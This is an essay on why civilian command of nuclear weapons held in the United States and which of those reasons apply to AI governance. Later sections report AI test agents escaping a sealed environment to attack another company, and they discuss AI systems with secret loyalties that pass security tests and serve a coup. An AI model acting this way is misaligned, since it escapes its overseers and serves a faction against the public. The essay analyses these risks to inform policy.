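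Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons left governments with a choice. He found several more demanding strategies with plausible military reasoning and powerful supporters. In 1947, a presidential commission under the physicist Karl Compton argued that the atomic bomb made universal training more necessary, because every town would need disciplined men to cope with an attack. In 1957, an advisory panel urged Eisenhower to add about $25 billion for fallout shelters, more than half of annual defence spending at the time, but he did not adopt the plan. Supporters of relocating factories also had a military argument, since a few bombs could destroy an industry concentrated in a few cities.

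The Soviet Union had the same technology but kept a huge conscript army alongside its nuclear weapons and ran its arms industry through central planning. Nuclear weapons therefore do not automatically produce a small state, though Krasner had argued only that they made one possible. The contrast also cannot isolate the effect of antistatism, because the Soviet Union had been a dictatorship for decades before its first test, had long land borders, and was holding down an empire in eastern Europe.

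The two explanations work better together. Nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to be powerful, and American politics made that attractive. The combination had a drawback that neither Friedberg nor Krasner emphasises. A strategy that relied on bombs to reduce the need for soldiers required bombs that were ready at short notice, which strengthened the case for giving the services custody of them and giving commanders advance permission to fire. Antistatism may have limited conscription and taxes while making civilian command of the weapons less secure.

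Allies reduced the burden too. Lewis Douglas, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's budget director, warned before Pearl Harbor that retreating from the world would eventually mean "a totalitarian state at home". The National Interest compares his warning with the later case for containing the Soviet Union. Allied armies in Europe supplied soldiers whom Americans would otherwise have had to provide. But Douglas's prediction can't be tested, because the United States didn't retreat, and the alliance also weakened American custody of the bombs in Europe.

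### The national security state

Many historians start with the institutions that the government built. In *A Cross of Iron* (1998), Michael Hogan described how the Truman administration created a national security state, a set of permanent agencies for preparing for war. The National Security Act of 1947 set up the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council and began to bring the armed services under one secretary. Hogan thought the result could have been much worse if officials had not worried constantly about preserving democracy and avoiding economic damage. But in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he also listed harms, including less money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs and "an increasingly imperial presidency".

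Grossman (2002) argues in *The Early Cold War and American Political Development* that the new agencies had wide discretion and little supervision, and that they came to treat political opponents at home much like enemies abroad. He calls the result a "civic garrison", a country that kept elections but narrowed the range of acceptable opinion. He does not claim that it was a totalitarian police state.

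One of Grossman's examples is the Federal Civil Defense Administration, which Congress created in 1950 to prepare the public for nuclear attack. He draws on Guy Oakes's book *The Imaginary War* (1994), which describes how the agency used social science and advertising to teach Americans to control their fear. Its planners worried that a panicking public would make the threat of nuclear war less believable. In 1952 the government paid about $15 million to the main media networks and $40 million to leading social science foundations, in 1998 prices, and these figures cover only declassified records. Such a programme is compatible with free elections, but it makes the test of public knowledge harder to pass, because officials were trying to manage what citizens felt about nuclear war while withholding facts about fallout.

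Friedberg considers the historians' account incomplete rather than wrong. He agrees that the American state was much larger in 1950 than in 1930, but says it was smaller than it could have been and than many influential people thought it had to become. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare the Cold War state with the country's earlier traditions, as Hogan mainly does, or with plans that failed, as Friedberg does. Nearly all of Hogan's facts are compatible with the view that antistatism prevented something worse.

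Later history supports Friedberg's argument on the size of government but not on secrecy. The Congressional Research Service calculates that mandatory spending, mainly pensions and health care, grew from 4.8 to 13.7 per cent of GDP between 1962 and 2025, while the spending that Congress votes each year, which includes defence, fell from 12.3 to 6.2 per cent. Federal spending therefore grew mostly for reasons that had little to do with war. But a secret agency can do a lot of harm on a small budget. The plutonium injections, the misleading statements about fallout and the case against Oppenheimer cost very little, so a limit on taxes would not have prevented them.

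### What the technology prevented

Bomb material is scarce and takes enormous plants to make, so a government can monopolize it. No company, militia or rebellious general is known to have built a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the government's monopoly also let Truman keep the bombs' nuclear material with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

Nuclear material and technology can escape such a monopoly. In 1965 inspectors could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and never fully established where it had gone. In Pakistan, the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. Born and colleagues use his case to show that the scientists who help a government control its weapons need supervision too. A more basic objection is that the monopoly keeps bombs in the government's hands without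 giving citizens any control over the government. In 1945 George Orwell expected the same costly factories to help despots.

The bomb is also almost useless for governing a population. It cannot arrest a journalist or break a strike, and using it on a rebellious city would destroy the city and probably poison the government's own supporters. Leaders who want to seize or keep power would therefore still need police and soldiers, as they did before 1945. Leaders relied on them in India's emergency and Pakistan's coups. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is an even better test, because the plotters cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home and included the defence minister, who had one of the sets of equipment for authorising a nuclear strike. The coup still collapsed within three days because troops would not attack the crowds outside the Russian parliament.

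This convincingly explains why nuclear weapons did not lead directly to tyranny. But it does not apply to Russel Ayres's warning about the policing of plutonium or Elaine Scarry's about rulers who can fight without a mass army, because neither danger requires using the bomb against citizens.

A third feature is that many people have to cooperate before a weapon can explode, which makes a plot hard to organise and keep secret. Born and colleagues add that because soldiers must carry out a strike, they may sometimes protect a country from an irresponsible civilian leader.

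But the number of people who must cooperate can be small. The decision to use French nuclear weapons would normally involve three people: the president and two senior officers. In Europe around 1960, one pilot with a lightly guarded aircraft might have been able to start an American nuclear strike. The need for cooperation helps explain why no officer used a weapon alone, but it gives little reason to think a president would be stopped.

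### Obedient officers

American officers were in the habit of obeying civilians long before 1945. George Washington gave up his command to Congress in 1783, and later generations treated his example as part of what it meant to be an officer. Congress controlled promotions and budgets, so obedience also served officers' careers. If the habit helped preserve civilian control, we would expect officers to have obeyed even when they had the means to disobey.

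In the late 1950s, officers held unlocked weapons and did not misuse them. They argued with presidents and lobbied Congress, but they accepted the final decision. Coded locks cannot explain this restraint, because they came later.

Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a government monopoly of the material, but its army has repeatedly overthrown elected governments, which suggests that the technology does not by itself create a norm of military obedience to civilians. In China and the Soviet Union, by contrast, officers generally obeyed civilians who did not face free elections. The Soviet Communist Party had its own political directorate inside the armed forces to enforce this. Obedience protects whoever is in charge, so it helps democracy only if voters can choose that person.

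The norm is hard to measure, and there is a risk of inferring it from officers' obedience and then using it to explain that obedience, which would be circular. Comparing the United States with Pakistan reduces this problem, though the two countries differ in many other ways. American officers also never had to show the same obedience during a nuclear war.

### Rivals and critics

Several organisations within the government competed for money. In October 1949, senior naval officers told the House Armed Services Committee that the Air Force's plan to win a war by atomic bombing was militarily doubtful and immoral. The Navy had its own reasons to object, since the Secretary of Defense had just cancelled its new aircraft carrier while the Air Force was getting more bombers. But the dispute let legislators and newspaper readers hear people who knew the subject argue about nuclear strategy. In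 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose scientists could find faults in designs from Los Alamos.

Rivals expose each other's failings, but not the ones they share. None of these organisations wanted to disclose the advance orders to commanders or to spend less on nuclear weapons overall. The Navy soon wanted nuclear missiles for its submarines, and competition gave the two weapons laboratories more reason to propose new bombs. The Soviet Union also had competing weapons laboratories and missile designers, but their disputes stayed inside the state. Rivalry improved democratic control in the United States only where Congress, the press or independent experts could hear the arguments and act on them.

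Scientists and citizens had more freedom to start such arguments in the United States. They helped win a civilian AEC, and their later campaigns changed nuclear tests, missile sites and reactor rules. Born and colleagues note that Americans often move between official nuclear posts and jobs outside government, which spreads expertise among people who can criticise policy. They also judge that Congress has the strongest combination of legislative, budgetary and debating powers of the legislatures they studied.

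The treatment of dissident scientists shows how much the wider political system mattered. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, privately urged Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov lost access to secret work in 1968 after one of his essays appeared abroad, and the government sent him into internal exile in 1980. The United States treated Oppenheimer unfairly but did not banish him, and other scientists continued to oppose official policy in public.

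Organised critics cannot explain most of the United States' success in keeping control. They had the most influence over visible local decisions and the least over the use of weapons. Civilian command also survived in France, where outsiders had very little effect on nuclear policy.

### The bomb that fell on North Carolina

Unlike the other reasons, which lowered the chance of disaster, luck explains what happened when those protections were not enough. Born and colleagues judge that the risk of nuclear use has been relatively low, but write that there have been "too many close calls".

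One of the best-documented cases happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy became president. A B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke apart in the air, and three of its eight crew members died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four million tons of TNT, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The break-up triggered most of the steps in one bomb that normally followed a deliberate release. Its parachute opened, its timers ran and its firing system sent a signal when it hit the ground. A single switch in the cockpit controlled the last barrier to a nuclear explosion, and the crew had left that switch in the safe position.

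Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at the Sandia laboratory, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memorandum that became public in 2013. He concluded that only one simple, low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed the switch, and that this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert.

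Engineering and chance both helped prevent an explosion. Designers had included the switch, and it worked, but nobody had designed the aircraft to break up without causing that particular short circuit. An explosion would have killed a great many people and spread fallout over a much larger area. Eisenhower's advance orders were still in force, and a commander who could not reach the president might have mistaken the explosion for an attack. The officers' habit of obedience would not have stopped such a commander from firing, because he would have been following orders.

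Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, a country would get through 80 years safely about 92 per cent of the time. At 1 in 100 the figure would be about 45 per cent, and at 1 in 50 about 20 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a tiny risk and one that most people would find intolerable.

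Over eight decades, luck had much less to do with the survival of elections and liberties in ordinary years. But no nuclear weapon has exploded in an American city, so no one knows whether Congress, the courts and the press would have recovered their powers afterward.

### Which reasons survive comparison?

A condition shared by every nuclear-armed country cannot explain why only some of them are democracies. The table compares four of these countries. The entries are rough judgements, and those for the Soviet Union describe it before the reforms of the late 1980s.

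| Condition or result | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly of bomb material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons useless for policing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officers accept civilian rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the party | No |
| Strong antistatism | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rivals argue in public | Often | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Critics can organise | Yes | Yes | No | To some extent |
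| *Result: civilian command* | Held | Held | Held | Failed |
| *Result: competitive elections* | Continued | Continued | None | Interrupted |

A state monopoly and the bomb's uselessness for policing appear in every column, so they cannot explain the differences, though they may have made control easier everywhere. Britain had a powerful central government and continued to hold free elections, which counts against the view that democracy needed American-style antistatism. Friedberg could fairly answer that Britain was a smaller power under American protection and never faced the same pressure to mobilise. Even so, Britain, France and Israel suggest that an established habit of competitive elections matters more than a particular theory of limited government.

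The evidence supports the following order of importance, from the strongest reason to the weakest.

1. Officers already accepted civilian rule, and the civilians already had to win elections. This best explains why command held in the 1950s, when physical safeguards were poor.
2. Power was divided among the president, Congress, courts and rival agencies, and antistatist beliefs made people willing to use those divisions. This limited mobilisation and gave outsiders more influence than they had in other nuclear-armed democracies, though it did little about secrecy or sole authority.
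3. Nuclear weapons gave the country great military strength without a mass army. This made a smaller state possible, but politicians still had to choose it.
4. Citizens and scientists organised. They changed important decisions, but the main structure of civilian command and elections would probably have survived without them.
5. The material was easy to monopolise, the weapons were no use for policing and their use needed several people. These conditions blocked some routes to disaster in democracies and dictatorships alike.

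Luck has no fixed place in this order because its importance depends on the outcome. It may have been the main reason there was no nuclear explosion on some days, but it may have had very little to do with whether Americans could vote.

Military obedience ranks first with fair confidence, because Pakistan had nuclear weapons without that norm and lost civilian control. The order of the second and third reasons is much less certain, because both were present throughout the Cold War and Eisenhower's choices reflected a dislike of big government as well as confidence in the bomb. New records could also change the ranking. For example, evidence that American commanders in the 1950s had seriously prepared to use nuclear weapons without permission would weaken the case for military obedience and make luck look more important.

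## Which of these reasons apply to artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising faces. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable systems, and American officials often compare their work with the bomb. According to War on the Rocks, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. If the comparison were close, the American nuclear record would be mildly reassuring, because civilian command and free elections survived. But most of the reasons they survived are weaker for AI. One reason is that nobody can govern a population with nuclear weapons, whereas AI could be very useful for governing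 one.

### What the comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It argues that most uses of the comparison do not depend on the two technologies being alike, in response to the frequent objection that they are too different.

Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. A few cite the 1946 plans for international ownership of fissile material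 to make equally drastic proposals for AI easier to discuss. Proposals to copy nuclear institutions directly are less common and draw more criticism, especially proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz found more optimism about domestic safety rules, where researchers look to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nuclear liability law.

This defence of the comparison is fair, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, because differences between the technologies also count as lessons. Similarity matters much more for predicting whether a democracy will keep control. Whatever protected American democracy from the bomb will protect it from AI only if it is also present for AI. Hatz sorts the literature into four groups, covering early development, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety, and none of them deals mainly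 with this problem.

In 2026 Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published an essay in Russian that questions the nuclear model. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland did so partly because of the cost, and one or two different decisions could have turned the Cuban missile crisis into war. Institutions therefore deserve less credit than their admirers give them, including inside the United States, where luck helped prevent a nuclear explosion.

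### Scarce chips and copyable models

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised computer chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the finished product. The chips resemble enrichment plants in that they are expensive and only a few companies can make the best ones. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, therefore propose controlling chips much as governments control fissile material.

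The resemblance ends once a model is trained. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a government that controls the plants that make these materials also controls the number of bombs. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, which are a computer file, can copy them at almost no cost and without the data centre that produced them, and some developers publish their models' weights. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

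Chip controls would still have some effect, because a model also needs chips to run. A thief with a few machines could not run as many copies as a company with a large data centre. But chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is hard to find. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in the review, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

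Nuclear accounting was never perfect, as the missing uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania, showed, but an inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen. It can't reveal that someone has copied a model's files, because the originals are still in place. A government that wants to control AI through scarcity has its best chance before a model is trained.

### Private owners

The federal government started the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it the owner of the nuclear material and the plants. Private companies build AI with private money. An opinion piece in Mint calls this the crucial difference and says it makes the two undertakings "polar opposites". The essay in Minval adds that commercial incentives push companies to develop AI faster than governments can regulate it.

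War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with a president who can order a nuclear strike alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that others might use to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. A president at least has to win an election, and can face impeachment, removal under the Twenty-fifth Amendment or an officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order. AI executives have "no democratic mandate" and answer mainly to investors. The presidential safeguards are probably weaker than War on the Rocks suggests, since all of them could easily come too late to stop a strike. Company heads also have to obey laws that other people write, but voters cannot remove them, and no law requires them to ask anyone else before most releases.

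Losing state ownership matters less than it may seem, because a state monopoly does not make a country democratic. The Soviet Union and Pakistan had state monopolies too. Aaron Friedberg might count private ownership as a strength, because a government that has to buy its AI from several companies cannot simply command the technology. These companies compete, and some of their employees have resigned publicly to warn about the risks. However, companies that can resist the government may also be able to resist voters.

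### Could AI replace the people a ruler needs?

Unlike a bomb, AI can itself be used to watch people. It can search messages, match faces and compare records from many sources. Russell Ayres feared in 1975 that the hunt for stolen plutonium would lead to informers and wiretaps. At the time, someone had to listen to each recording, which limited how many people the police could watch. AI removes much of that limit, which makes mass surveillance cheaper whether or not the government has a good reason for it.

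Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. The three researchers describe how AI that is more capable than people across most kinds of work could make this help unnecessary:

1. A head of government or a military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
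2. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
3. A few officials or executives could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

The Soviet coup of 1991 failed because troops would not attack the crowds. That safeguard would be lost if machines that followed orders replaced the troops. The best explanation of American success, that officers already accepted civilian rule, also depends on people. Officers spend years learning whom to obey and may resist an unlawful order, whereas an AI system has only the limits that its makers gave it, which someone may be able to change.

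*AI-Enabled Coups* is a forecast, and much of it depends on machines that can do physical work. Armies still need people to occupy buildings, repair vehicles and guard prisoners. Courts, legislators and rival agencies could use AI to detect a plot if their systems are about as good as the plotters'. A well-designed machine might also refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would.

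Davidson and his colleagues recommend measures that would make this more likely. Developers would set rules against such misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. Governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. These measures would partly serve the same purpose as coded locks and the two-person rule, which let a government use a dangerous tool without trusting any one person. A useful warning sign would be a fall in the number of people whose refusal could stop a military or police operation. Automating a riot squad would reduce that number far more than automating a payroll office.

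### Speed and proof

Nuclear weapons developed quickly, with less than three years between Roosevelt's approval of the full-scale plants and the destruction of Hiroshima. But the United States then had four years before the first Soviet test, and could spend the first year arguing about who should run the programme.

AI developers have much shorter leads. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are only a few months apart and that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the competitors, so his figures call for some caution. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would wait at least six more weeks before starting the main training of its next model, and he described even this as a significant concession. By comparison, Senator McMahon's committee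 spent much of two months in 1945 just learning nuclear physics.

AI may also speed up its own development. Amodei proposed that companies wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). Two weeks might be enough for engineers to run tests, but not for a legislature to hold a hearing and pass a law.

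The danger of AI is also harder to see. The essay in Minval argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without constant instructions, in an environment meant to be sealed. According to War on the Rocks, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information for their task. This alarmed officials in Washington, but it was remote from most people's lives and did no widespread damage.

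Visible proof does not always lead to restraint. After the first Soviet test, most Americans wanted the hydrogen bomb. Proof was most useful to citizens when they could collect it themselves, as they did with fallout in children's teeth. Anyone can test an AI model that a company has released. Outsiders know much less about models that companies use only internally, and often have to rely on the companies to report what went wrong.

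### Checks that already exist

Elections, courts and a free press do not depend on the physics of uranium, so they should carry over best to AI, and they have already had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026. OpenAI called the suit unfair. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading developers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. From the start, these institutions have had powers over AI companies that they never had over the bomb, because a private company can be a defendant in an ordinary court.

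The public already lacks information about how the government judges AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their release. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration was not publishing the scheme's rules. A group of organisations asked it to publish them in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that members of Congress needed full access to the framework while considering a law on the same subject. Some test methods may deserve secrecy because they could help an attacker. The general rules for judging a model are more like the cost of a bomb programme, which voters can know without learning how to build a bomb.

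| Reason | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Every bomb needs its own material | Chips are scarce, but weights are easy to copy | Partly, mostly before training |
| State ownership | The government owned material and plants | Private companies own the leading American models | No |
| Useless for domestic rule | A bomb cannot police people | AI can watch people and do officials' work | No, AI has the opposite effect |
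| Many people must cooperate | Crews and officers can refuse | AI could replace people who might refuse | Yes for now, but less as AI improves |
| Slow pace | Rivals needed years to catch up | Rivals are months apart | Weakly |
| Visible proof of danger | Hiroshima and measurable fallout | Real incidents, but little widespread harm | Weakly |
| Existing checks | Elections, courts, Congress and the press | The same institutions, with few laws written for AI | Yes, with gaps |

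### The 1946 law applied to an AI company

Congress could try to use the methods of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to control a company that has trained a frontier model in its own data centres, sells access to it over the internet and is about to train a better one.

| Method in the 1946 Act | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of material and plants | The company's chips and data centres | Chips abroad |
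| Civilian custody of finished weapons | The weights, including any decision to publish them | Stolen copies and models that others have published |
| Yearly production order from the president | The number and size of training runs | Better methods discovered between orders |
| Commissioners whom the Senate confirms | Release decisions that executives now make | Pressure from a president who can dismiss commissioners |
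| A congressional committee's right to information | Test results, incidents and plans | Dangers that the company has not looked for |
| Restricted Data | Designs and training methods | Ideas that are already in print |
| Ban on unauthorised possession | Other companies and the armed forces | Foreign governments |

Custody kept bombs away from generals, but it would work quite differently for AI. A bomb in a government store affects nobody until someone uses it, whereas people use a popular AI model every day for work, study and private questions. The government could hold the model's weights and let the public use it remotely, as customers already do. Officials might then be able to read millions of private conversations and influence the model's answers.

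An independent commission would also be weaker today than in 1946, because *Trump v. Slaughter* probably allows a president to dismiss its members without giving a reason. Congress could still require Senate confirmation, but this would restrain a president only when a seat was vacant.

The Restricted Data rules would be the worst part of nuclear law to copy for AI. AI researchers have already published a great deal and many of them live abroad, so a secrecy law would leave foreign rivals with much of what they need. It would also hide risks from the American public. The courts never decided in the *Progressive* case whether such a law can cover privately developed ideas, so the government would probably face years of litigation.

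The committee's right to information applies to AI much better, because it does not depend on scarce material or on who owns the company. So does the ban on unauthorised possession, which covered even the Army. A similar rule could forbid any agency to use AI to command weapons or watch the population unless Congress had approved that use. This would address the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* more directly than any control on chips.

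### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed what can happen without such a rule. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special policy for government users. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. The two remaining restrictions covered watching citizens and replacing soldiers, the uses of AI that most weaken the historical protections.

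The talks failed. In early March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let the department bar the company's products from its own work and its contractors' work.

The government's best argument is that authority over the armed forces belongs to elected officials. Voters elect a president, who appoints the secretary, and Congress decides what is lawful. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits is making a decision that belongs to those officials, much as a bomb factory would if it claimed a say in choosing targets. The department also feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency had found that the model would not answer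 their questions, and the company had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms.

Anthropic could reply that a private company may decide what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. It argued that Congress wrote these laws for hostile suppliers that might sabotage equipment, and that Hegseth was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. People with rare skills have long threatened to withhold them to influence policy. Anthropic's refusal has a precedent in 1945, when Enrico Fermi warned that scientists could not work for the government unless research was free.

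The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them, finding that the designation did not meet the law's requirements and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority therefore did not require bad intent. It also concluded that a disagreement over contract terms, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. The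 dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second law required malice too. Only the California court ruled against the department, although War on the Rocks wrote that the courts had found its action "unlawful".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force. In September, the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude in its classified work, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

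In its dispute with Anthropic, the government has a strong case that a supplier should not have final authority over military operations. It could have acted on that principle by buying another model. Its case for also restricting Anthropic's business with other contractors is weaker, because such restrictions give every supplier a reason to keep quiet about how the government might misuse its products. However, the appeals court accepted that less restrictive measures were not reasonably available.

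OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits that seem similar to those it rejected from Anthropic, though the exact terms may differ. OpenAI also says that companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast. Legislation would be more democratic than either side's position in the dispute. Anthropic wanted to enforce two limits by contract and the Pentagon wanted none beyond existing law, so neither position would have given Congress a new vote on whether soldiers may let a machine decide to kill.

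### The White House accord

The federal government's main agreement with the industry is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

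Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor will check it independently.
4. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so companies can largely decide who examines them and how. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to Congress or the public. After the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission publish its advisers' safety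 reports, but an AI company could keep a similar report private without violating the accord.

The accord may still be useful. A signed promise gives employees, journalists and investors something to hold a company to, and auditors could develop methods that a later law makes compulsory. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

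On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. Baker Botts adds that the force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set their first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees are also due to hold their first reviews by then. These deadlines make the promises easier to check,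 but a company that misses one faces no stated penalty.

### Should the public own the most powerful AI?

Under public ownership, the government would control AI directly instead of relying on companies' promises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it reckless to let a start-up control machines far more capable than people, and he trusted a constitutional chain of command more than a chief executive. He did not insist on formal nationalisation, and suggested that companies might work under government direction as defence contractors do.

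There are good arguments for public ownership of AI development. Elected officials would decide what to build and release, and voters could remove those officials. A public project would not have to release a model early to please investors. It could guard its weights as the government guards bombs, and if the government merged the leading American developers, they would no longer race one another. Citizens could also share more directly in the profits. The history of the bomb offers some support for public ownership, because civilian ownership in 1946 gave an elected president control over production decisions.

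But the Atomic Energy Commission also misled people about fallout, hid experiments on patients and judged the safety of reactors it was promoting. Citizens had a theoretical right to control the agency because it was publicly owned, but secrecy kept them from exercising that right. A government AI project would probably be secret too, since protecting the model weights is one of the main reasons for having such a project.

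The stronger objection is that a government owning all the most capable AI might need fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers each year to run the country, whereas one that owned all the bombs still needed them. There would also be no outside company that could refuse to help it, which is why Davidson and his colleagues want several independent suppliers. Had the government owned Claude, its officials could have removed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without a public argument or a court case.

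Public ownership looks riskier than private ownership at present, because a government can regulate, sue or break up a company, while citizens have fewer ways to restrain a government that no longer depends on them. This could change if one company moved so far ahead that regulators could no longer restrain it. Supporters of public ownership could also reasonably answer that private companies might become just as dangerous, and that Congress could divide control of a public project among several bodies.

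The most useful parts of the 1946 Act do not require public ownership. Congress could give its committees a legal right to see test results and incident reports, and could forbid agencies to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance or force without congressional approval. Giving that right to several committees would be wise, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became a promoter of the industry it was supposed to oversee.
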